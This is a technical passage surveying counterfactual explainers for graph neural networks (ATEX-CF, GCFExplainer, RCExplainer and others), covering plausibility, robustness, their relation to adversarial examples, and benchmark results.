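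The explainer can delete existing edges near the target node or add new edges suggested by an attack method called GOttack. GOttack looks for nodes whose position in their local structure, such as the centre of a star, gives them a strong influence on the target node. Each candidate edge has an adjustable number between −1 and 1. The explainer adds the edge if the number is above 0.5, deletes it if the number is below −0.5, and otherwise leaves it alone. If more edges qualify than the user allows (five by default), the explainer changes only those with the largest numbers. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers, using a common shortcut that ignores the cutoffs when computing gradients.

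The loss resembles CF-GNNExplainer's, with an extra penalty for edits that greatly change how many neighbours a node has or how tightly those neighbours are connected to each other. Afterwards, the explainer removes the least important edits one at a time, as long as the label stays changed. In one test, this step reduced the average explanation from 1.71 to 1.62 edits and halved the running time.

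*ATEX-CF* illustrates the benefit of adding edges with a loan model that approves applicants who have an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections. Deleting edges can only make her case worse, but one new connection gets her the loan. In a test on Cora, a citation network, the explainer changed about 70 per cent of predictions when additions and deletions had equal edit costs. When the cost of an addition exceeded the whole edit budget, so that only deletions remained, the share fell to 42 per cent. These results do not settle whether an edge chosen for its power to fool a model also explains that model.

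*A Completion-Aware Framework* gets its additions from a link predictor, a model trained to guess which edges are missing from a graph. The link predictor learns from graphs in the domain and takes the desired class as an input, so it proposes edges typical of that class. The explainer then combines a few of the most likely additions with a few deletions and checks which combinations flip the target model's label. A link predictor should propose more ordinary edges than an attack would, because it is trained to predict edges that actually occur.

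### One set of counterfactuals for many graphs

A chemist with thousands of molecules that a model labels mutagenic can't read thousands of separate explanations. GCFExplainer, the method of Huang and colleagues, replaces them with a set $\mathbb C$ of $k$ shared counterfactuals. It aims for the highest coverage, the share of the input graphs $\mathbb G$ that lie close enough to a member of the set:

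$$\text{coverage}(\mathbb C)=\frac{\big|\{G\in\mathbb G:\min_{C\in\mathbb C}d(G,C)\le\theta\}\big|}{|\mathbb G|}.$$

Here $d$ is the graph edit distance divided by the total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs, so a given distance allows more edits between large molecules than between small ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of formaldehyde, which a model labels mutagenic, and formic acid, which it doesn't. Turning formaldehyde into formic acid takes three edits: relabeling a hydrogen atom as oxygen, adding a new hydrogen and joining the two. The molecules together have 9 atoms and 7 bonds, so the distance is 3/16. Formic acid would cover formaldehyde at any $\theta \geq 3/16$.

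Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by reduction from Maximum Coverage, in which one must pick $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. They turn each item into an input graph and each set into a counterfactual graph, so that a counterfactual covers an input exactly when the set contains the item. To do this, they construct a classifier that accepts only certain star-shaped graphs, and they let a single edit add or delete a whole group of labels. The theorem therefore rules out a fast exact method that works for every classifier (unless P equals NP), but the problem may be easier for trained GNNs.

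GCFExplainer finds an approximate answer by taking a random walk across a map of all the graphs near the inputs, where a path joins any two graphs that differ by one edit. The probability of stepping from graph $u$ to graph $v$ is proportional to $w(u,v)\,N(v)$, where $w$ is a weight that steers the walk towards useful graphs and $N(v)$ counts earlier visits to $v$. Only graphs with the desired label accumulate visits, so the walk keeps returning to a few counterfactuals in each region of the map. GCFExplainer then builds its set from the most visited counterfactuals, repeatedly adding the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

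Huang and colleagues report that GCFExplainer achieves 46.9 per cent more coverage than the best explainers that treat one graph at a time, although it is designed to maximise coverage. It relies on a type of walk known to settle on a varied and representative set of points. *COMRECGC* (2025), which uses the same type of walk, notes that the known guarantees hold only when the initial steps are equally likely in both directions. A walk that favours counterfactuals doesn't meet that condition, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

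### Which explainers work with queries alone?

Papers in this field often describe an explainer as model-agnostic, usually meaning only that it works with many kinds of GNN. An outside auditor without access to the model's internals may not be able to use it. Prado-Romero and colleagues class 14 of their 15 methods as model-agnostic, yet they mark 5 of those 14 as needing that access. CF² probably needs it too, because it adjusts its masks by gradient descent through the target model.

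CF-GNNExplainer is also described inconsistently. Prado-Romero and colleagues mark it as needing access in their table, but their text says it relies only on the input and the model's decision. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, the doctoral thesis that includes the method, calls it model-specific, meaning that it requires full access to the model's inner workings. This is accurate because step 4 of the algorithm needs gradients. Lučić defends the choice by arguing that people who need explanations often have the model, and that it is somewhat contradictory to interpret a model while treating it as a black box, but accepts that auditors may not have such access.

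Most of the survey's remaining eight methods are built for particular uses, such as molecules, brain networks, recommendations or whole datasets. Only GNN-MOExp explains predictions about single nodes, but it is mainly a factual method, and it returns acyclic subgraphs whose size the user must fix in advance. An auditor who could only submit queries about U would do better to adapt Abrate and Bonchi's random search, which needs no gradients, training data or probabilities. The auditor could also train a substitute model on the answers to many queries and explain the substitute, as GREASE does for recommender systems, but the explanation would be only as good as the substitute's imitation of the original model.

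The newer query-only explainers have other requirements. GDCE-I, for example, needs enough graphs from the same domain to train a diffusion model, and a payment platform is unlikely to share those graphs.

| Method | Edits allowed | Access to the target model | Other data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | delete edges | gradients | none |
| XPlore | add or delete edges, change features | gradients | none |
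| Abrate and Bonchi's search | add or delete edges | predicted class | none, or labelled example graphs |
| MMACE | add, remove or change atoms and bonds | predictions | none |
| MEG | add or remove atoms and bonds | predictions and internal vectors | rules of chemistry |
| CLEAR | add or delete edges, change features | predictions, according to Prado-Romero and colleagues | training graphs |
| D4Explainer | add or delete edges | gradients | training graphs |
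| GDCE-I | add or delete edges, change node and edge types | predicted class | training graphs |
| *ATEX-CF* | add or delete edges | gradients | candidate edges from an attack method |
| GCFExplainer | add or remove nodes and edges, change node labels | predictions | the set of graphs to be explained |

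## When a changed graph is not a good explanation

By the usual definition, an explainer succeeds when it finds a nearby graph that the target model labels differently. The definition doesn't require that this graph could exist, or that the edits have much to do with the original label. For example, "dealing with two more clean accounts would have cleared U" is a valid and minimal explanation, but it tells the account holder almost nothing about what U did that led to the label.

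### Graphs that cannot occur

Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual graph resembles graphs that can occur in its domain. It is easiest to test in chemistry, where each type of atom forms a limited number of bonds (its valence) and the atoms in a molecule are normally all connected.

Kosan and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals stay in one piece. They used CF² and RCExplainer, two explainers that only delete bonds, and compared the number of connected counterfactuals with the number expected if counterfactuals were connected as often as the molecules in the test set. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) introduced RCExplainer in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*.

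| Dataset | Explainer | Connected graphs expected | Connected graphs found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | RCExplainer | 233 | 70 | below 0.00001 |
| Mutagenicity | CF² | 207 | 0 | below 0.00001 |
| AIDS | RCExplainer | 17.6 | 8 | below 0.00001 |
| AIDS | CF² | 1.8 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| MUTAG | RCExplainer | 11 | 9 | 0.55 |
| MUTAG | CF² | 4 | 1 | 0.13 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if counterfactuals were connected as often as real molecules. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, about 19 of them in the test set, so the significance test could hardly have detected a difference. The Mutagenicity result is clear, but it follows largely from the type of edit. RCExplainer deleted about one bond per molecule, and deleting a bond splits a molecule unless the bond is part of a ring.

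Bechtoldt and Bender tested valence with RDKit, a chemistry program that rejects molecules whose bonds break the rules. Most general-purpose explainers don't assign a type to the bonds they add, so Bechtoldt and Bender treated each added bond as a single bond, the type least likely to exceed an atom's limit. They report the share of all inputs for which an explainer produced a valid molecule that also passed a separate check against a second model (the surrogate test, described below). Dividing this by the share that passed the second check gives the share of valid molecules among those counterfactuals:

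| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
| CF² | 99.6% | 0% |
| C2Explainer | 0.4% | 15% |
| XPlore | 9% | 34% |
| UCExplainer | 59% | 50% |
| D4Explainer | 91% | 100% |
| GDCE-I | 84% | 42% |

C2Explainer, like XPlore, can add edges and change features. UCExplainer, a later method by Giorgi and colleagues, can return an atom that is several elements at once, so Bechtoldt and Bender replaced each such atom with its strongest element before testing. D4Explainer's high figures cover few molecules, because it changed only 14 per cent of predictions on Mutagenicity and 29 per cent on Benzene. RDKit accepts 97.6 per cent of the unedited molecules on Mutagenicity and 89 per cent on Benzene, where the dataset's limit of 25 atoms cuts some rings short.

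CF² does almost perfectly on Mutagenicity in Bechtoldt and Bender's valence check, although Kosan and colleagues found that none of its counterfactuals on that dataset were connected. The two groups used different target models, but their results are compatible. Deleting a bond never gives an atom too many bonds, so a molecule broken into fragments can still pass the check. In Bechtoldt and Bender's test, CF² deleted about 60 per cent of each molecule's bonds.

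In the Benzene dataset, the label is whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, so an explainer that only deletes has to break the ring. RDKit can't interpret a partial aromatic ring, which probably explains the zero for CF². GDCE-I can instead replace one carbon in the ring with nitrogen, which removes the benzene ring without removing any bonds.

Improving an explainer on other measures can make its counterfactuals less plausible. GDCE-I has a setting for how strongly it pushes a graph towards the new label. When Bechtoldt and Bender raised it from 1 to 5 on Mutagenicity, the share of predictions it changed rose from 74 to nearly 100 per cent and the edits became smaller. But the share of valid molecules among the successful counterfactuals fell from 85 to 78 per cent.

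Payment networks have no equivalent of valence, so explainers use general measures of a graph's shape. The penalty in *ATEX-CF*, for example, includes a term for changes in nodes' numbers of neighbours:

$$\sum_{i}\frac{|\deg'(i)-\deg(i)|}{1+\deg(i)},$$

where $\deg(i)$ and $\deg'(i)$ are node $i$'s numbers of neighbours before and after the edits. Suppose a and b have dealt only with U, and two clean strangers have each dealt with one other account. Deleting U's edges to a and b costs 2/5 for U and 1/2 for each of the other two, or 1.4 in total. Adding the two strangers also costs 1.4. Neither change affects the penalty's other term, which concerns how tightly neighbours are connected to each other, so the total doesn't favour the explanation based on U's real contacts.

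The penalty can also favour the less plausible edit. *ATEX-CF* gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant who needs one more connection, and calls a link to a billionaire implausible and a link to a peer feasible. But a link to a billionaire with 99 connections adds 1/100 to the penalty, while a link to a peer with three connections adds 1/4.

### What an implausible graph is good for

An implausible graph can still show where the model's decision boundary lies. If deleting three bonds in a nitrobenzene group changes the prediction, the model depends on those bonds, even if the remaining graph is not a molecule. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes model-level explanations, which describe changes to the input that change the model's output, from real-world explanations, which describe changes that would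 change what the model is meant to predict.

A model-level explanation is enough for an engineer checking whether a toxicity model uses the nitro group at all, but not for a chemist who wants a compound to synthesise or an account holder who wants to know what to do.

Even the engineer has to be careful, because the model is extrapolating when it labels graphs unlike its training data. If a molecule loses its nitro group and also falls into pieces, either change could have altered the label. The engineer could check by breaking the molecule somewhere else and leaving the nitro group in place. If the label still changes, the nitro group may have had little to do with it.

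### The resemblance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that makes a model err, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Freiesleben points out that the same optimisation problem yields both adversarial examples and counterfactuals:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')+\lambda\,d'\big(f(x'),y_{des}\big).$$

The first term keeps the new input $x'$ close to the original $x$. The second pushes the output of the model $f$ towards a desired label $y_{des}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

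Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought such examples used less suitable distances and often described impossible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the two as formally equivalent. According to Freiesleben, Browne and Swift reject both of these differences, because a poorly chosen distance still gives a possible explanation and attacks also work on real objects. They think the difference is whether the inputs mean something to people, as an income does on its own and a pixel doesn't. By this standard, "U dealt with two more clean accounts" counts as an explanation because anybody can understand it, so we can't use the standard to identify what is wrong with that answer.

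### Intent

Lucic and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, which are meant to fool a model, from counterfactuals, which are meant to explain it. They add that attacks on graphs typically try to degrade a model's overall performance, while their explainer deals with one node at a time. This difference doesn't always hold, because some attacks target single nodes, and *ATEX-CF* gets its candidate edges from such attacks.

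People with different intents can receive the same changed graph. A compliance officer who asks why U is suspicious and a fraudster who asks how U could escape detection might both get the answer "add two clean contacts". Freiesleben therefore rejects intent as a definition, arguing that a definition should not depend on what somebody wants to do with the object.

Lucic and colleagues also take CF-GNNExplainer's high accuracy on planted motifs as confirmation that its explanations are informative and not adversarial. This is a better argument than one based on intent because it concerns the edits themselves. But it works only on datasets with planted motifs, and U's platform has no planted motifs to check against.

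### Misclassification

Freiesleben's main proposal is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. To show this, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, because there are still inputs on either side of a decision boundary, but it has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies an input. Freiesleben adds a second, minor difference: a counterfactual must be the closest input with another label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

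The argument shows that some counterfactuals are not adversarial examples, but any particular counterfactual may still be one. With two more clean contacts, the platform would clear U. If the account's holder is a fraudster, the extra contacts don't change that, so the new label is wrong and the changed graph is adversarial. If the holder is honest, the new label is right and the original label was wrong. So whether the explanation is adversarial depends on whether the holder is a fraudster, which is what the platform is trying to predict.

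A laboratory test might settle the question for a molecule, but it is less clear what would settle it for an account history that never happened. Freiesleben applies the term "adversarial" only to inputs that have a true label. The answer also doesn't affect how well the explanation describes the model, because clean contacts dilute the average whether or not U's holder is honest.

Misclassified counterfactuals may be common for graphs. Freiesleben explains that the search often produces them for images because there are vastly more possible images than training images, so the nearest image with a different label probably lies where there is no training data. The space of possible graphs is also vast, so an explainer that can add any edge can easily leave the region that the training data cover.

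### Robustness of the flip

Bechtoldt and Bender propose a third criterion, that a change of label should not depend on a fragile irregularity in the model. A good counterfactual should be plausible, and most of the graphs near it should also have the new label.

This doesn't favour the more informative explanation for U either. After U adds two clean contacts, it has six contacts, and losing any one of the three clean ones returns its score to 1/2, so half of the possible deletions undo the counterfactual. If U instead drops a and b, it keeps c and d, and losing d returns its score to 1/2, so half of the possible deletions undo this counterfactual too.

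Checking all the plausible graphs around a counterfactual is rarely practical. Bechtoldt and Bender instead train a second model, the surrogate, separately from the target model $\Phi$ but using its predictions. They then check whether each counterfactual also gets the new label from the surrogate. The non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of successful counterfactuals that pass this check, and the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) is the share of all inputs for which the explainer finds one that passes:

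$$\text{NA}=\frac{\text{inputs flipped for both models}}{\text{inputs flipped for }\Phi},\qquad \text{NAFR}=\frac{\text{inputs flipped for both models}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

They tested six explainers on the same target model, a graph convolutional network. Besides the two molecule datasets, they used PROTEINS, where the model predicts whether a protein is an enzyme, and TWITTER, where it predicts a tweet's sentiment from a graph of its words. Each cell gives NA and then NAFR, as percentages.

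| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Benzene | PROTEINS | TWITTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 82 / 51 | 97 / 55 | 96 / 73 | 67 / 13 |
| C2Explainer | 81 / 56 | 92 / 61 | 87 / 37 | 67 / 4 |
| XPlore | 64 / 59 | 89 / 60 | 81 / 65 | 58 / 8 |
| UCExplainer | 94 / 15 | 91 / 18 | 93 / 22 | 89 / 47 |
| D4Explainer | 96 / 13 | 100 / 29 | 92 / 12 | none / 0 |
| GDCE-I | 91 / 89 | 97 / 86 | 88 / 75 | 96 / 95 |

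XPlore changed 92 per cent of predictions on Mutagenicity, but more than a third of those changes did not hold for the surrogate. An explainer can also get a high NA by succeeding only on easy cases. D4Explainer scores 100 per cent on Benzene, but only over the 29 per cent of molecules for which it found a counterfactual. GDCE-I has the highest NAFR on all four datasets, though not always the highest NA.

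The surrogate is an imperfect copy of the target model, so some failures may be its own errors. An NA of 82 per cent would therefore mean something different if the two models agreed on 85 per cent of unedited graphs than if they agreed on nearly all of them. This matters most for TWITTER, where the target model is right only 65 per cent of the time on two classes of similar size.

A counterfactual can pass the test and still be adversarial. Attackers who can't see inside a model often train a surrogate and attack that instead. Freiesleben notes that this works because adversarial examples transfer between models trained for the same task. Two models that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes. U's two clean strangers would probably pass too, because any surrogate that had learned to average flags would also clear U.

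### When the quirk is what matters

An auditor might object that the surrogate test discards the most important findings. The platform makes its decisions with the target model, quirks included. If changing an irrelevant edge clears an account under this model alone, the people affected have a legitimate interest in knowing. The change of label is a fact about the target model even if a second model's label stays the same, so it is odd to measure fidelity to the target model by agreement with another.

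The auditor and the account holder need different things. The auditor wants to know where the model fails, so a quirk that affects only one graph is a useful finding. The account holder wants to know why the model labelled U as it did, and usually assumes the answer applies to similar accounts. A quirk that disappears after a small change doesn't support that assumption. Freiesleben allows for both uses and suggests that research on adversarial examples could help with counterfactuals meant for finding bugs or contesting decisions.

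The objection is right about how to report the results. Counterfactuals that fail the surrogate test are still true of the target model, so an audit should list them separately instead of discarding them. For an account holder, it makes more sense to leave them out. Freiesleben also doubts whether surrogates suit counterfactual explanation, because an unfaithful surrogate gives misleading explanations. That doubt applies mainly to explainers that search for counterfactuals on the surrogate, but Bechtoldt and Bender search on the target model and use the surrogate only as a check.

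### Boundaries shared by many graphs: RCExplainer

RCExplainer is designed to avoid quirks during the search instead of filtering them out afterwards. Bajaj and colleagues argue that an explainer fitted to each graph separately easily overfits to its noise. They look for edges whose deletion lowers the model's confidence as much as possible, and they want the explainer to select the same edges when random noise changes the graph slightly.

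The method relies on a property of many neural networks. A GNN for whole graphs first turns the graph into a vector and then classifies the vector. If the network uses piecewise linear functions, such as one that turns negative values into zero, the boundaries between classes in the space of these vectors consist of flat pieces. Each piece has an equation $B_i(z)=w_i\cdot z+b_i=0$, and the sign of $B_i(z)$ shows which side of it the vector $z$ is on. RCExplainer uses these pieces as follows:

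1. Take a sample of training graphs and compute a boundary piece from each. The piece comes from the gradient of the gap between the model's two highest class scores. Bajaj and colleagues sample 50 pieces per class.
2. Choose a few pieces that together enclose as many training graphs of one class as possible and as few graphs of other classes as possible. The enclosed space is a decision region. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so the method adds one piece at a time.
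3. Set the enclosed graphs aside and repeat until every graph of the class belongs to a region.
4. Train a small neural network that takes the vectors of an edge's two end nodes and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. Edges with a probability above 0.5 form the explanation.

Two terms of the training loss use the boundaries of the region that contains the input graph:

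$$\mathcal L_{same}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma\big(-B_i(z)\,B_i(z_S)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{opp}=\min_i\,\sigma\big(B_i(z)\,B_i(z_{-S})\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of pieces around the region and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The vectors $z$, $z_S$ and $z_{-S}$ represent the input graph, the explanation alone and the input graph without the explanation. A product of two $B_i$ values is positive when both vectors are on the same side of a piece. The first term is therefore small when the explanation alone stays inside the region, and the second is small when deleting the explanation moves the graph across at least one piece. Like CF², the method combines a factual and a counterfactual condition, but it measures both against boundaries that many graphs share.

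The averaging model uses the same boundary for every account. An account is suspicious if at least half of the accounts among itself and its contacts are flagged. An explainer that had learned this boundary would select edges to flagged contacts for every account. RCExplainer would never suggest connecting to the two clean strangers, but only because it can't add edges. For the same reason, it couldn't explain V. It also reads the target model's internal vectors, so an outside auditor couldn't use it.

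To test robustness, Bajaj and colleagues randomly changed some node features and edges, kept the graphs whose prediction stayed the same and explained them again. They measured how well the new explanation recovered the eight most important edges of the old one. RCExplainer was the most stable on all three graph datasets, though PGExplainer, a factual method, came close on Mutagenicity. A version of RCExplainer that used the model's confidence instead of the shared boundaries did significantly worse, which suggests the boundaries account for much of the stability.

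### Noise, other models and retraining

Kosan and colleagues also found RCExplainer stable, but their stability scores for counterfactuals are inflated for every method that makes few edits. They used the same overlap measure as for factual explanations, but applied it to whole counterfactual graphs, in which most edges are unchanged. The average molecule in Mutagenicity has about 31 bonds, and RCExplainer deletes about one. Two counterfactuals that each delete a *different* bond still share 29 of the 31 bonds, which gives a similarity of 0.94.

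On this dataset, RCExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.98 when Kosan and colleagues trained it from different random starting points. It scored 0.94 to 0.95 when they compared its counterfactuals for a graph convolutional network with those for three other types of GNN. They conclude that RCExplainer is robust to differences in architecture, but the scores are about what one would expect if the explanations for two architectures shared no bonds.

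How often RCExplainer finds a counterfactual can also depend heavily on the target model. On the AIDS dataset, it failed for 10 per cent of molecules when the target model was a graph attention network and for 93 per cent when it was a GIN, another type of GNN. Both models classified at least 98 per cent of test molecules correctly, so their accuracy does not predict this difference.

In *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as a part of the graph that passes both the factual and the counterfactual test. It must be guaranteed, not just expected on average, to keep passing them after the addition or removal of any edges up to a fixed number. For U, assume that these changes leave the explanation's own edges alone. The edges to a and b then fail after one change, the loss of d. The edges to a, b and c survive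 any one change but fail after two, if U loses d and gains a new flagged contact. The guarantee thus requires a larger explanation, and Qiu and colleagues show that verifying such an explanation can be co-NP-hard.

These tests disturb the graph, but a company may also retrain its model before somebody acts on an explanation. Freiesleben gives the example of a loan applicant who raises their salary as advised, only to find that the bank now uses a different algorithm. The evidence on how many graph counterfactuals remain valid after retraining is mostly indirect. The closest evidence comes from the surrogate test, which checks old counterfactuals against a newly trained model. On Mutagenicity, 9 per cent of GDCE-I's counterfactuals failed this test, as did 18 per cent of CF²'s and 36 per cent of XPlore's. Retraining on new data could change a model more than the surrogate test does, since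 the surrogate learns from the target model's own predictions.

Kosan and colleagues deleted factual explanations from the graphs in a dataset and trained a new GNN on what remained. The new GNN was often about as accurate as the original. The data evidently contain several patterns that support the same labels, so a retrained model may rely on a different one, which is another reason to expect failures.

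A minimal counterfactual is especially likely to fail after retraining because it usually lies just beyond the decision boundary. Suppose the platform retrains its model and the threshold for "suspicious" falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Adding two clean contacts gives U a score of 3/7, or 0.43, and swapping a flagged contact for a clean one gives exactly 0.4, so neither change clears U any longer. Deleting two flagged contacts still does, with a score of 1/3. All three changes involve two edits, so the definition treats them as equally good, but an explainer that broke ties by distance from the boundary would choose the deletions, which concern U's own past dealings.

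## How well the explainers work

### The measures and their names

The main measure of an explainer is validity, the share of inputs for which it finds a graph that changes the target model's prediction. An explainer can easily achieve high validity by rewriting the whole graph, which will usually change the prediction, so most evaluations also report explanation size, the average number of edits. This average covers only the inputs on which the explainer succeeded, so an explainer that succeeds only on easy cases appears to need few edits.

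To detect redundant edits, Villia and colleagues compute minimality, the share of subsets of an explanation's edits that leave the prediction unchanged when applied to the original graph. Suppose an explainer clears account U by deleting its edges to a, b and c. No single deletion clears U but every pair does, so three of the six smaller subsets leave the prediction unchanged and minimality is 0.5. Deleting only the edges to a and b scores 1. A large explanation can score well even if most of it is redundant. If an explainer makes 32 edits and only three particular ones are needed, seven-eighths of the subsets lack at least one of those three, so minimality is about 0.88.

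Motif proximity is the share of edits that touch at least one node of the motif that determines the label. It applies to artificial datasets, where researchers have planted that motif.

"Fidelity" is the most confusing name in this literature. Lucic and colleagues use it for the share of predictions that stay the same, so a low value is good. Villia and colleagues use it for the average fall in the model's probability for the original label, so a high value is good, although the closest counterfactual often lies just past the boundary and causes only a small fall. Prado-Romero and colleagues compare predictions with the true label $y$:

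$$\text{fidelity}=\mathbb 1[\Phi(G)=y]-\mathbb 1[\Phi(G')=y].$$

With two classes, this formula gives −1 whenever an explainer changes a wrong prediction, because the new prediction is right. Prado-Romero and colleagues tested a simple method that searches the dataset for the closest graph with a different prediction. On BBBP, a set of 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they can cross from the blood into the brain, the method changed every prediction but scored only 0.72, because the target model was right about 86 per cent of the molecules and wrong about the other 14 per cent (0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72). The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't separate the explainer's faults from the model's.

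### The picture in GNNX-BENCH

Kosan and colleagues describe GNNX-BENCH as the first benchmark of counterfactual explainers for GNNs. They ran RCExplainer, CF² with its factual term turned off, and CLEAR on six graph datasets. Each cell gives validity, then explanation size.

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 60% / 1.1 | 10% / 1.0 | 45% / 17 |
| Mutagenicity | 60% / 1.0 | 50% / 2.8 | out of memory |
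| AIDS | 9% / 1.0 | 2% / 5.3 | 16% / 165 |
| PROTEINS | 4% / 1.0 | 0% | out of memory |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 28% / 1.0 | 19% / 8.6 | 4% / 219 |
| ogbg-molhiv (molecules) | 10% / 1.0 | 4% / 10.5 | out of memory |

RCExplainer was the best of the three on most datasets, but it found no counterfactual for 91 per cent of the AIDS graphs and 40 per cent of the Mutagenicity graphs. Its explanations contain almost exactly one edit on average, so it seems to succeed mainly where a single deletion is enough. These results are for a graph convolutional network, and RCExplainer's success on AIDS varies widely with the type of GNN.

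CLEAR did better on AIDS but made about 165 edits per graph, while an average AIDS graph has 16 nodes and therefore only 120 node pairs. Either the larger graphs dominate the average or the count includes each edge twice, but in both cases CLEAR made so many edits that it was replacing the molecule.

The AIDS dataset remains difficult. Among the seven explainers that De Sanctis and colleagues tested in 2026, XPlore had the highest validity on it, at 32 per cent, followed by RSGG-CE at 20 per cent. XPlore may change atom features freely.

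### The 2026 comparison

By 2026 several explainers could both add and delete edges, but their inventors had mostly compared them with older methods that only delete. In September 2026 Villia and colleagues compared the newer methods with each other. For predictions about whole graphs they ran four explainers that treat one graph at a time:

- CF², which only deletes edges.
- D4Explainer, the diffusion method.
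- RSGG-CE, which trains one network to turn graphs of one class into graphs of another while a second network tries to tell the results from real graphs.
- GIST, which adapts a technique for transferring style between images. It crosses the decision boundary first and then works back towards the input.

The comparison includes GCFExplainer for reference, although it looks for counterfactuals that apply to many graphs at once. It also includes a baseline written for the comparison and called "Random", which is an exhaustive search despite its name. It tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions, starting with the smallest, and stops at the first graph that changes the prediction or when time runs out.

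The seven datasets include four artificial ones of 1,000 graphs each. Every graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes and consists of a random base with either a five-node ring or a five-node "house" attached. BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs add cliques as further classes. In BA-2Motifs-3Classes, a third of the graphs have a motif with one edge missing and form their own class. The real datasets are BBBP and two sets of sentences, Twitter and Graph-SST5, in which the nodes are words and the label is the sentiment. Villia and colleagues retrained every explainer on their own data splits.

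These results are for BBBP, whose molecules average about 24 atoms and 25 bonds. When an explainer returned several counterfactuals, the size and the fall in probability are for the best one.

| Explainer | Validity | Edits | Fall in probability | Minimality | Training time | Time per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.65 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 1 | none | 43 s |
| CF² | 0.22 | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 10 min | 1.6 s |
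| RSGG-CE | 0.34 | 4.7 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.3 s | 0.6 s |
| GIST | 0.38 | 28.0 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 3.5 min | 0.1 s |
| D4Explainer | 0.90 | 10.5 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 5.4 h | 6.9 s |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 16.8 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 75 min | 11 s |

The two explainers with high validity change a large part of the molecule. D4Explainer's 10.5 edits equal about 40 per cent of the number of bonds, and GCFExplainer's 16.8 about two-thirds. GIST made more edits than the average molecule has bonds and still failed on 62 per cent of molecules. The sentence datasets show the same trade-off between validity and number of edits. On Graph-SST5, D4Explainer reached a validity of 0.86 with nine edits and GIST 0.80 with 26, while CF² made two edits and reached 0.06.

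### What the exhaustive search implies

The baseline's 0.65 is a lower bound on the share of molecules that have a counterfactual within two bond deletions and two bond additions, because the search often ran out of time. A molecule with 24 atoms and 25 bonds has about 10.3 million combinations to try, far too many for a search that averaged 43 seconds.

RSGG-CE can add and delete edges and found a counterfactual for 34 per cent of the molecules. So it missed an existing counterfactual of four edits or fewer for at least 31 per cent. GIST missed one for at least 27 per cent. CF² is harder to judge because some of the small counterfactuals may require adding a bond, which CF² can't do.

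The average size of 1.6 means that at least 43 per cent of the successes needed only one edit. Changing one edge therefore flips the prediction for at least 28 per cent of all the molecules, more than CF² managed with any number of deletions. D4Explainer and the search both succeeded on at least 55 per cent of the molecules. All of these have a counterfactual within four edits, so many of D4Explainer's explanations were probably several times larger than necessary.

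Including training, the search took about two and a half hours for the 205 test molecules, against nearly six for D4Explainer. It was also faster on both sentence datasets. D4Explainer found counterfactuals for more inputs and would catch up in total time if many more graphs needed explaining. The search quickly becomes impractical for larger graphs, because doubling a molecule's atoms and bonds increases the number of combinations about 70-fold.

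These results don't make brute-force search a good explainer. Villia and colleagues note that its counterfactuals are often implausible, and a bond between two arbitrary atoms may flip the label only because of a quirk in the model. The target model wasn't very good either. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same team with the same baseline figures, reports that the model classified 82 per cent of the test molecules correctly. About 77 per cent of BBBP molecules cross into the brain, so always answering "yes" would do nearly as well. The search still sets a standard for small graphs, because a method that finds fewer and larger counterfactuals than brute force needs some other advantage, such as speed or plausibility.

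That earlier paper proposed its own explainer, DR-CFGNN, which combines deletions inside a factual explanation with additions from a link predictor. It beat the search on BBBP, with a validity of about 0.8 and three edits. It did worse than the search on the sentence datasets, where its validity was 0.42 on Twitter and 0.48 on Graph-SST5, with about four edits. The search had validities of 0.44 and 0.54, with 1.4 edits.

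### Planted motifs as ground truth

Validity, size and minimality don't indicate whether an explanation names the right part of the graph. Researchers check that on artificial datasets, where they know which motif determines the label. These are the motif proximity scores that Villia and colleagues report:

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs | BA-2Motifs-3Classes | BA-3Motifs | BA-4Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
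| Exhaustive search | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In Villia and colleagues' table, the random baseline ranks first or joint first on two datasets and second on a third, although they write that it achieves low scores. It comes last only on BA-2Motifs-3Classes.

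In a 25-node graph with a five-node motif, 110 of the 300 pairs of nodes include a motif node, so adding edges at random would score a little under 0.4. Deleting edges at random would score about 0.25, because roughly a quarter of the existing edges touch the motif. RSGG-CE and GIST score between 0.26 and 0.32, as one would expect if they ignored the motif.

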